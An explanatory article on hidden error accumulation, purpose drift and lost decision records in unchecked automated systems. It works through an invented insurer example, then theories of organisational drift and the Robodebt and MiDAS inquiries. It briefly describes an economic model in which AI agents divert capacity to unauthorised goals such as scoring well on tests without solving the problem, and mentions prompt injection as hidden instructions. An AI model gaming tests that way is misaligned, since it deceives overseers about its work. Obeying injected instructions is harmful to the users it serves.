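# Hidden risk in unchecked AI deployments: late discovery, drift from the original purpose and decisions nobody can explain

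## What builds up when nobody checks an automated system

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions, or prepares them for a person to sign, in work that clerks, underwriters and caseworkers used to do by hand. Some systems apply rules that people wrote. Others use machine learning to derive their rules from past examples, and some use a language model or an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as databases, email or code. An organisation that has no reliable way to check the results can accumulate wrong decisions for months. Meanwhile, the system or the work around it may drift from the purpose management approved it for, and the organisation may delete the records it would need to explain what happened.

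Common terminology is still "nascent", according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST. An invented example helps to define the terms.

### One claims office

An insurer receives 3,000 small household claims a day and gives them to a language model. For each claim, the model reads the customer's form, the photographs and the repair invoice, looks up the policy, and pays or refuses. Management approved the model for that job only.

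The ground truth for a claim is the correct answer needed to judge the decision, that is, whether the pipe burst and whether the policy covers the damage. The office rarely has that answer on the day it decides, and for many claims it never will. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives similar cases from other industries, such as fraud that a bank confirms only after a dispute ends, or a loan default that comes months after the loan.

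In the meantime the office needs a verification pathway, which is a standing arrangement for someone or something independent of the system to check its decisions against the facts and have them corrected. An experienced adjuster would qualify if she drew claims at random each week, investigated them without seeing the model's answer and had the power to reopen them. The more claims she draws, the more the check costs and the sooner it exposes a change. A clerk who confirms refusals using only the model's own summary would not qualify, because his information comes from the system he is checking. A consultant's annual report would not qualify either if nobody has to act on it.

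The invented office has no such pathway, so it is open to silent failure, in which the system keeps running and its usual monitors read normal. The time to discovery runs from the first wrong decision a fault causes until the responsible organisation recognises the fault, so an alert that nobody reads does not count as discovery.

### How the wrong decisions add up

In its simplest form the number of wrong decisions is a product:

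wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days until discovery

When the error rate changes partway, the errors in each period have to be calculated separately, by multiplying errors per day by the number of days. For its first 30 days, the model gets 0.5% of claims wrong, or 15 a day. Then its supplier installs a new version that misreads one common layout of repair invoice, treating a deposit as proof that the bill has already been paid. Errors rise to 2%, or 60 a day, and nobody at the insurer notices for 150 days.

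(3,000 × 0.005 × 30) + (3,000 × 0.02 × 150) = 450 + 9,000 = 9,450

Had the office found the change after 10 days, the total would have been 450 + 600 = 1,050.

That ninefold gap somewhat overstates the benefit of quick discovery, because the two totals stop at different dates. An office that repairs the fault on day 40 goes back to 15 errors a day and has made 3,150 wrong decisions by day 180. The delay adds another 6,300.

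The calculation also assumes that wrong decisions stop on the day of discovery, which they seldom do. Engineers track detection and mitigation separately. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for example, measures the time from the onset of a fault to each. If the insurer spent three weeks arguing with its supplier before the errors stopped, that would add 1,260 wrong decisions to its total. Still, for silent failures the wait before discovery is probably the longer part. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which followed one AI agent system in production, reports that such failures took ten to a hundred times longer to detect than to repair. The faults that lasted longest in that system were the ones furthest from any existing test or observer, and code complexity had little to do with it. This is one team's experience and the ratio is rough, but it is consistent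 with the claims office example, where repair might mean restoring the old model version in an afternoon.

### Why the usual monitors read normal

Most software monitoring covers whether the system answers, how fast it answers and how often it returns an error. A model that wrongly refuses a claim passes on all three, because it produces a well-formed letter within seconds and raises no error. Rao and colleagues' report distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. An office can have a great deal of operational data and almost no information about whether its refusals are right.

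The fault can also lie outside the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources, none of which covered a whole production system from end to end, and describes how data preparation errors can pass unnoticed into an otherwise healthy model. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports cases described by 37 practitioners in seven focus groups. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another described mistaken settings in the rules that turn a model's scores into actions. The change was technically valid and the system behaved normally, but the action was wrong.

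A more careful office might watch the share of claims that the model refuses. If that share was 12% and all 45 additional daily errors were refusals, it would rise to 13.5%, but a week of wet weather could cause the same rise. A team in one of Leest and colleagues' groups said it would treat a jump from 5% to 20% in its model's positive predictions as a clear warning. The insurer's rise would be far smaller. If the new version made as many additional wrongful payments as wrongful refusals, the share would not change.

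Complaints are a poor substitute for checks, because the decision itself affects which mistakes get reported. Customers who receive money in error have little reason to write in. Some of those the model wrongly refuses will appeal, and others will pay for the repair themselves. If one wrong decision in fifteen ends in a successful appeal, the office sees one such appeal a day before the change and four a day after it. Treating four appeals in 3,000 decisions as the error rate gives 0.13%, when the true rate is 2%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* explains that if answers arrive late for reasons unconnected with the decision or the answer, the measured error is only out of date, but if the decision determines which answers arrive, the measurement is also biased. Complaints fall into the second case, so the office's figure would stay biased however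 long it waited.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls blindness to a failure incidental when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, and structural when nothing computed from the available signals could distinguish the failing state from the healthy one. The insurer's blindness was incidental, because a test set of invoices in every common layout would have caught the fault in its system. When a refused customer never appeals, the blindness is closer to structural, and only a new investigation of her claim would show whether the refusal was wrong.

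It is hard to say how often deployed systems fail silently. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, including all five failures of evaluation but none of the four infrastructure failures. However, a single independent researcher chose and labelled the cases, most were severe, and failures of evaluation count as silent by definition. In the incident set used in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), the deploying organisation's own monitoring detected 24 incidents and outsiders detected 456. That ratio is also weak evidence about faults in general, because a company that quietly finds and repairs a fault has no reason to publish it. Both counts are at least consistent with the claims office, where the customer is the first to know about a wrongful refusal.

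### Distance from the purpose, and reasons nobody can recover

Over the 180 days, the insurer accumulates wrong decisions and decisions whose reasons nobody can reconstruct. The system also drifts further from the purpose the insurer approved.

Drift from intent is a growing gap, whatever its cause, between what an organisation approved a system to do and what the system does in practice. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) gives the standard mathematical definitions of two causes, using X for the inputs and y for the correct answer. Data drift, which the survey calls "virtual" drift, is a change in p(X), the mix of inputs, from what the system was built or tested on. After a wet winter, for example, the office may receive a far higher share of flood claims than its test set contained. Concept drift is a change in p(y|X), the probability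 of each answer given the input, so that an old rule gives wrong results. If the insurer starts covering storm damage to fences in April, a system that still refuses those claims is wrong, even though the claims look the same as they did in March. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that concept drift is most likely to go unnoticed during the wait for ground truth, the confirmed correct answers. During that wait, the office's last confirmed results become both older and less representative of current claims.

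Other causes lie with people and suppliers. A provider update is a change by a model's supplier that alters its behaviour for the organisations using it, like the new version that misread the invoices. Process drift is a change in the human work, rules or uses around a system that nobody weighed against its original purpose. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes how either can happen while the paperwork stays in order. Staff defer to a tool that management bought as decision support, until its output is in practice the decision. A department takes a model meant for summarising documents and uses it to rank or screen them. A routine update prompts no new review because the file still points to the original authorisation. Erpenbach offers an argument and no data, but the argument shows why distance needs an entry of its own. If the insurer's managers start to pick customers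 for fraud investigation from the model's claim summaries, every summary may be accurate and every payment correct, and the company is still doing something that nobody examined. (The IT audit association ISACA uses a neighbouring phrase more narrowly: ISACA's *Intent Drift in the Age of Agentic AI* concerns security controls whose original rationale no longer matches the threat.)

To explain a decision later, the office needs a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, instructions, tool results, output and human actions behind it. With a good record, the office can attempt a replay, running the decision again to see whether the same result follows and why. If it finds a fault, it can also conduct a lookback, a review of past decisions to identify and correct those the fault affected. Often, parts of the record exist but are not much use. Practitioners in Leest and colleagues'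 study stored version histories, but one said that nothing automatically matched a configuration change with the shift in results that followed.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. Suppose the insurer deletes its decision records after 90 days. If it discovers the fault on day 180, it has records only for days 91 to 180. Of the 9,450 wrong decisions, 4,050 were made before then, and the office can no longer identify them or show why the model made them. If it had discovered the fault on day 40, none of those records would have been deleted yet. Missing records also prolong the errors, because without the model version on file, nobody can match the rise in refusals to the supplier's update.

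When a system drifts from its original purpose, it makes more errors, because it handles cases its tests didn't cover. Those errors also take longer to find, because the office's test claims still represent the old work. The records become less complete too. A log designed for payments, for example, has no field for the reason a customer was put on a fraud list. Undiscovered errors then lead to more drift, because a system that has run for three months without a reported problem looks successful, and managers tend to give successful systems more to do.

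### From a count of errors to harm

The figure of 9,450 counts all wrong decisions equally, but administrators who have to rate such systems give some more weight than others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decisions, assigns an impact level based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The insurer can reverse some errors by paying a month late after an appeal, but if a refusal leaves a family in a damp house through the winter, a cheque in spring can't undo the harm.

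Some errors affect later decisions. If an insurer's pricing software treats a refused claim as a sign of risk, a claim refused because of one misread invoice raises the customer's premium the next year and perhaps the year after. If the insurer trains its next model on this year's decisions, the new model learns to treat the misreading as correct. A count of errors would include only one in each case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes early detection as valuable because it limits the opportunity for harm to spread. This benefit is separate from reducing the number of errors.

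Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If 100,000 customers each make four claims and the error rate is 2%, there will be 8,000 wrong decisions however the errors are distributed. If the errors are random, the chance that a given customer gets four wrong decisions is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, so there would probably be no such customer. But if the errors follow a fixed trait, such as living in a town where the only plumber uses an invoice that causes them, the same 2,000 customers get all 8,000 wrong decisions, four each.

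*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines systemic failure as a person failing with every decision-maker in a set, such as every employer she applies to. Its measure of homogeneous outcomes adjusts for overall accuracy, because less accurate systems produce more systemic failures even when they have no tendency to fail the same people. Without this adjustment, high accuracy can hide homogeneous outcomes.

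Several different systems are not necessarily better than one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) tests the usual objections to using a single algorithm for all decisions of a given type, and warns against settling the matter by analogy with crop failure. It finds that considerations of information favour several algorithms if the single one is only about as accurate as each of them, but that result does not decide the question when the single one is clearly more accurate.

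### The process that the system replaced

Human clerks also misread invoices, skip pages and apply outdated rules, and many of their mistakes never come to light. Software defects give some evidence of how long human mistakes can last. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites work by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which defects took between one day and more than 11 years to surface, with medians typically close to or below 90 days. Code is a loose analogue for insurance claims, but the range shows that mistakes could go unnoticed for years without AI.

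A fair test therefore compares the system with the process it replaced, on the same cases and with the same effort spent looking for errors. If the insurer's clerks got 1% of claims wrong, they made 30 wrong decisions a day. The model made fewer for its first 30 days and more after the update. Counting from the start, the two totals are equal 15 days after the update, at 1,350 wrong decisions each, and the model does worse from then on. If the insurer discovers the fault 10 days after the update, the model has still made fewer wrong decisions than the clerks would have. If discovery takes 150 days, the model has made 9,450, compared with 5,400 for the clerks. The error rates are the same in both cases, so which process did better depends only on how long the fault went undiscovered.

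The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. When forty clerks handle an insurer's invoices, they work differently, so a customer whom one clerk treats wrongly may be treated correctly by another next time. A model that misreads an invoice layout will misread it every time. But errors with a single cause are also easier to trace. If the insurer has kept its records, it can search for that layout to find the customers it has to repay, whereas it has no comparable way to find the clerks' mistakes.

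## Theories of why errors stay hidden and practice moves away from intent

Staff at the invented claims office went 150 days without noticing a fault they could have repaired in an afternoon. Software engineers, sociologists and economists have all tried to explain how competent organisations miss such easily fixed faults for so long. Their explanations overlap but identify different causes, so different evidence would count against each.

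### Debt between the parts

Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that skips tests to ship a product early saves time at first, but maintenance is slower later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), from their experience at Google, that machine learning adds a kind of debt that is harder to see because it lies in the connections between systems. Reviewing any one program's code will therefore miss it.

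One source of this debt is entanglement. A model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter how it uses the others. Another source is the undeclared consumer, a system that reads a model's output from a log or shared file without the model's owners knowing. A third is the feedback loop, in which a model influences the data it will later learn from, or two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, two investment companies' trading models can influence each other without any technical link, because each reacts to prices the other has moved.

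Sculley and colleagues warn that even improving a model's input can do damage. If the input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably adjusted to the error, and correcting the input without notice makes that adjustment wrong. The insurer's claims model, for example, might compare each invoice with an estimate from a repair-price tool that another team runs. The tool adds 20% sales tax to prices that already include it, so it values a £1,000 bathroom repair at £1,200. Honest invoices for that job are spread evenly between £800 and £1,200. The claims model has learned to refuse any invoice above the estimate, which works well because only padded invoices exceed £1,200.

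Then the other team finds and removes the tax error. The estimate drops to £1,000 and the tool does better on all its own tests. Nobody has changed the claims model, but it now refuses the half of honest invoices that fall between £1,000 and £1,200. If bathroom repairs make up one claim in fifty, or 60 a day, the office wrongly refuses 30 customers a day, and its overall refusal rate rises from 12% to 13%.

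The problem gets worse when the team retrains the model on invoices that the insurer has paid. These invoices now run from £800 to £1,000, so the new estimate is £900 and the model refuses 45 honest customers a day. The next retraining lowers the estimate to £850. Meanwhile, the fraud department, an undeclared consumer of the model's output, has been copying refusals from a log to decide which plumbers to investigate. Its list fills up with plumbers who charge slightly more than average.

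The evidence for this theory comes from engineering experience and includes no counts. Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict metric, and add that a team's speed doesn't show that its debt is low. The theory would look weak if companies that kept a full list of who uses each output found their faults no sooner than others did, or if the longest-lived faults usually sat inside a single component. Entanglement explains how the error got into the claims office, but not why people who could have looked for it didn't.

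### How a departure becomes the rule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and explained it as the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. For years, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Engineers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but under pressure from repeated delays, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather but were overruled. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

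In Vaughan's account nobody had to act in bad faith. The people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely thought it was safe.

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the insurer did employ an adjuster to check 200 random claims a week. In a busy quarter, her manager cuts the sample by a fifth. Nothing goes wrong, so 160 becomes the normal number, and the next cut starts from there. After eight such quarters, she checks 34 claims a week. No manager would have approved a single cut from 200 to 34, but each cut removed only a fifth of the current sample.

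A run of good outcomes is also weaker evidence than it feels. If a fault destroys one launch in fifty, twenty launches in a row will still succeed about two times in three. NASA found out at once that it had been wrong, but failures in the claims office give no visible sign, so a quarter without reported problems is hardly evidence that the system works.

Practical drift is a related idea from Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour. Princeton University Press, which published his book *Friendly Fire*, describes practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook studied a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The accident killed 26 people, according to *Catch the invisible drift*, an article in the safety trade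 magazine ISHN.

The engineers Vaughan studied knew about the erosion and kept reinterpreting it, whereas practical drift can happen without any warning sign. At the insurer, the written procedure might require a clerk to open the customer's photographs before confirming a refusal. Clerks with a hundred files a day stop opening the photographs because the model's summary is nearly always right. The audit team has read the procedure, assumes the clerks have looked at the photographs, and checks only that the form is complete. Both groups behave sensibly given their workload, but the process has drifted, and a refusal can now pass through two departments without anyone looking at the evidence.

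But a single accident can support more than one theory. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey attributed the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisations involved. An investigator using their theory would look for missing or weak controls from the top down, while one using Snook's would spend a week watching what the clerks do.

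### What happens to the analogy in AI

Writers on AI have used Vaughan's idea since 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. No headline-grabbing case had yet caused real economic harm, and Willison had been worrying that people might not care until one did.

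Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms are at work in the companies that build the most capable models. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each release that passes without disaster lowers the requirements for the next one. The division of labour keeps safety findings from the people who make decisions, and outside oversight loses its independence. On oversight, they compare AI companies, which write and enforce their own safety policies, with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety analysis for the certification of the 737 MAX.

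That aircraft also illustrates drift from intent. Its flight-control software MCAS, which pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes, began as a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Reviewing each change on its own would not have been enough to catch the drift; someone had to compare the final system with the original one.

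The analogy has several weak points, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of them. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether a language model's odd output is a warning or normal behaviour. AI developers also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Most importantly, the signs of normalisation, such as repeated revisions of a safety policy, are equally consistent with an organisation that is learning, and the paper accepts that "consistency is not proof". It cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every high-risk industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare, but researchers who set out to apply a concept tend to find it.

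Practice can deviate from a standard only if one exists, and many ordinary companies that buy a claims model have presumably never written down how often someone should check it. Barkett and colleagues suggest that in that situation, whatever the industry happens to do becomes the baseline.

They also propose a test that could prove them wrong. Changes to a company's safety rules should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalising deviance. A small version of the same test could use the insurer's records to check whether the adjuster's sample shrank after reassuring results or after busy quarters.

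### Cheap execution and scarce checking

An organisation could resist all these pressures and still find that it can't afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy on that possibility. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that equals people across most kinds of work.) They line up all tasks from *i* = 0, the easiest to automate, to *i* = 1, the hardest, and give each task two costs:

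cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

*K* stands for the available computing power and knowledge, *w* for the wage, *t*(*i*) for the time until the true outcome is known, and *S* for the stock of human experience. A firm automates a task when automation costs less than *w*. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the budget for it, *B*.

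As computing power (*K*) grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%. *K* does not appear in the second formula, so more computing power does not make verification cheaper. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Work that is hard to automate but easy to verify stays with human artisans.

With *w* at £30 an hour, *S* at 1 and *B* at £20, the insurer can check whether an invoice was misread in 15 minutes, at a cost of £7.50. Finding out whether a pipe burst suddenly or had been leaking for years takes a six-hour inspection, which costs £180. Once the software is cheap enough, the insurer automates both judgements but verifies only the invoice. In the model's second stage, automation takes away the routine work that trains future experts. Experience then declines, and if *S* falls to a quarter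 of its old level, verifying even the invoice costs £30, which exceeds the budget.

This conclusion depends far more on some assumptions than on others. In the core model, the wage and the budget are given. Catalini and colleagues expect liability law and insurance to raise the budget, which would allow more tasks to be checked. They also assume that the cost of verification is proportional to the time it takes for the truth to emerge, because somebody is liable for the outcome throughout. That is reasonable for a venture capital fund, but for the insurer it confuses the length of the wait with the work of checking. An adjuster who reopens a year-old claim may need no more time than she would have needed on the first day, as long as the evidence survives.

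The most important assumption is that one AI system cannot reliably verify another. If it could, the cost of verification would also fall as computing power grows, and the gap might never open. Catalini and colleagues assume that the two systems share blind spots, which they represent with a penalty set far above 1. Shared blind spots are plausible where both systems learned from the same data, but the size of the penalty is an empirical question, and they did not measure it.

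The scarcity of checkers is also less serious for some faults than the model implies. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will have to check by sampling, and point out that the verified share of output then falls as volume grows. But if 2% of claims are decided wrongly, a random sample of 150 contains three wrong decisions on average, whether the office decides 3,000 claims a day or 300,000. A few adjusters can therefore discover a common fault in a very large system, but they can't correct every decision or find very rare faults.

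The theory would fail if reliable checking became cheaper as fast as execution did. Checking is already easy in some fields. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which a person can verify without knowing how the machine found them. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction within regulated firms. A tool that extracts fields from documents pays for itself even if a person reviews every output, because checking the output takes much less effort than producing it. In work that depends on judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so a tool under full review does not pay for itself. If a clerk needs ten minutes to decide a claim and nine to check the model's decision, automation saves the insurer one minute per claim with full review and ten without it.

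### Who saves and who pays

Those ten minutes appear in the insurer's accounts within a month. The errors appear later, if at all, and often in somebody else's accounts.

The split begins with the individual employee. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI system and how closely to check the result, and the model keeps her payoff separate from her employer's. If she hands over the whole task, her cost is:

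cost of using the AI + cost of checking + (chance the AI is wrong × chance she catches it × cost of redoing the task)

An employee who checks an AI's work spends time on each check and more time redoing the work when she finds an error. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, a two-minute check catches 80% of those errors, and redoing a claim takes ten minutes, checking adds an average of 2.16 minutes per claim. She loses nothing by skipping the check unless her employer can tell that she skipped it.

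The same applies to an insurer and its customers. Suppose that a check costs £3 and always finds the error, that the average claim is worth £500, and that the model is wrong in 2% of its payments and 2% of its refusals. Checking a payment saves the insurer £10 on average, which is more than the £3 fee. Checking a refusal is worth £10 on average to the customer, but it costs the insurer just over £12. The insurer pays the £3 fee and an average of about £9 that it would otherwise have kept, rather than the full £10, because one in fifteen wrongly refused customers would have won an appeal anyway. An insurer that considered only its own money would therefore check payments but not refusals.

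Catalini and colleagues call unchecked deployment "privately rational". The firm compares the cost of verification with only the part of the loss that it expects to bear itself, and others bear the rest. Where the law makes a firm pay for the whole loss, the same calculation favours checking. The incentive theory therefore predicts that organisations discover errors that harm them sooner than errors that harm their customers. Equal discovery times would be evidence against the theory.

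### When errors should correct themselves

Some people would say the market corrects these problems without special checks. An insurer that refuses valid claims loses customers to one that pays them, learns from complaints where the faults are, and makes fewer mistakes with next year's model.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) comes closest to a formal version of these theories. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, writing in a personal capacity. In his model, AI agents divide their computing capacity between the owner's work and an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity they divert, the less useful AI work is left for production. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work brings in more profit. Because the agents also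 value profit, they have a reason to divert less.

This discipline weakens if diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms. Such a loss reduces profits but doesn't change the agent's test score, so useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, and the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but these values are AI-generated estimates rather than measurements of the economy.

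The more important limit for the insurer is that Pinter does not count honest failures as diversion. When the claims model misreads an invoice, the cause isn't a trade-off against profit, so changing prices won't make it more accurate. People have to notice ordinary errors. That should work when the person affected can quickly recognise a wrong decision and can either take her business elsewhere or make the deployer pay. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. It should also work when the deployer bears the loss at once. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code. Sculley and colleagues cite the case as an example of hidden debt, but the firm could hardly have overlooked a loss of that size in its own account for months.

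A customer with a refused claim is in a much worse position. She can't see how the model reached its answer, she may believe the refusal letter, and she has already paid her premium for the year. Someone who depends on a state benefit has no other provider to turn to.

Better models help, but their success can weaken the checks on them. If errors fall from 60 a day to 30, but the office becomes more confident and takes 450 days to notice a fault instead of 150, the total number of errors before discovery rises from 9,000 to 13,500. The repair-price tool was also a better model than the one it replaced. The argument for self-correction is therefore strongest for products whose users can see the mistakes and leave. Evidence that insurers with more competitors find their wrongful refusals sooner would strengthen it considerably.

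### How often and how fast

None of these theories includes an estimate of how often drift leads to harm. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. The cases include no organisations that drifted just as far without an accident, so they can't show what share of drifting organisations come to harm.

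The economic model has the same gap in mathematical form. Catalini and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which AI systems do what people intend, and show that it decays exponentially without any human oversight. Its half-life is 0.69 / (η × Δ), where Δ is the gap between the share of tasks that machines can do affordably and the share that people can verify, and η is how sensitive the system is to that gap. With a gap of 0.4, alignment halves in about 17 years if η is 0.1 a year, and in about four months if η is 5. The paper gives no measured value of η, and its argument is equally compatible with both figures. Choosing between them would require real cases with a known time to discovery.

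## Public inquiries into government systems that went wrong for years

Most cases with reliable dates come from governments, because a public inquiry can make an agency hand over emails and legal advice that a company would keep private. Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Ombudsmen and state auditors have narrower powers, but they can also ask who knew about a fault and when.

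The systems in these cases applied fixed rules written by people, and as far as the public record shows, none used machine learning. The cases are still relevant to AI because the origin of the rules had little to do with why the errors lasted. Agencies had stopped checking individual decisions against the facts, or they ignored the people who did check. Fixed rules should also be easier to check than a learned model, because they give the same answer every time, no supplier can change them overnight, and anyone with the specification can work through an example by hand. An agency that overlooked a faulty rule for years would probably not have spotted a faulty model any sooner. The cases don't provide evidence about faults that only learning systems have.

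### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and claimants report what they earned each fortnight. Centrelink, which makes the payments, had long compared those reports with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Staff treated a mismatch only as a lead, and followed it up by asking for payslips or contacting the employer.

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink. Its purpose was still to recover overpayments, but Centrelink now accepted much weaker evidence. The policy blog Austaxpolicy explains that the scheme cut back human investigation of mismatches and, for many people, calculated the overpayment from income averaged over the whole financial year. Claimants had to prove the average wrong.

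A simplified example with round numbers shows the error. A woman receives A$550 a fortnight while unemployed. Her payment falls by 60 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. From July to December she has no work, truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights, and receives A$7,150. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, and the tax office passes on only that yearly total.

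averaged income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

payment due on that income = 550 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = A$10 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × (550 − 10) = A$7,020

She owes nothing, but the calculation has moved half her wages into months when she had no job. Checking her start date would have been enough to reveal the mistake. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so a test on people with steady wages would have found no fault. The errors affected casual workers, students and people who had just found a job, who are also the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

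The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later established that government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme raised its first debt, that averaging did not fit the legislation. According to the commission, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted with it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases between those dates. Each ruling helped only the person in that case, and Centrelink kept sending the same letters to everyone else.

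The tribunal was a verification pathway in that it was independent, looked at the facts and could cancel a debt, but it worked one case at a time and could not stop the scheme. Other watchdogs did no better. Barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the commissioner criticised both the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office.

Deanna Amato, a claimant, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government agreed to orders stating that the decision-maker had no material that could support the debt. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

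When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back a total of about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, claimants appealed against the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

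Reviewing the past debts was simple for a task of its size, because each file clearly showed whether the debt relied on averaging. The government set to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so nobody had to reconstruct what each person had earned in 2012. As a result, some people who really had been overpaid kept the money. Refunds could not repair the worst harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

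### MiDAS: fraud findings without a caseworker

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and its goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). These goals do not suggest a system meant to accuse people of fraud.

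But the agency also let MiDAS decide whether a claimant had committed fraud and set the penalty, in many cases without staff looking at the file. A fraud finding requires a judgement that the claimant meant to deceive, and a mismatch between two databases can't establish that. In a federal lawsuit, claimants' lawyers alleged that some false accusations came from income spreading, in which MiDAS divided a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, the same error Robodebt made over a longer period.

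The clearest early sign of trouble was the backlog of appeals. It passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and in appeals that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. The backlog began to build before MiDAS, so the system did not cause all of it, but such a low success rate was strong evidence of a problem somewhere. The backlog also delayed this evidence, because the agency could not learn from an appeal whether its decision was right until a judge had ruled.

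Many of the accused never appealed. In 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give people proper notice of the fraud accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Auditors reported in April 2016 that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The poor notices also kept cases away from judges who would have recognised the mistakes.

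The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the system's launch. That is the best available date for when it recognised the fault, although it measured the damage only later. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 50,000 past cases involving 40,000 people. Staff began with more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of those decisions were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

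Open Minds gives a similar figure, 92%, but it comes from appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. An error rate based on appeals would normally be too high, because people who appeal usually have a good case. Here it was within a point of the rate in the full review of computer decisions, because nearly every decision was wrong and it made little difference who appealed. The appeals therefore gave a good estimate of the error rate long before the review, but they could not be used to identify the thousands of people who had never appealed.

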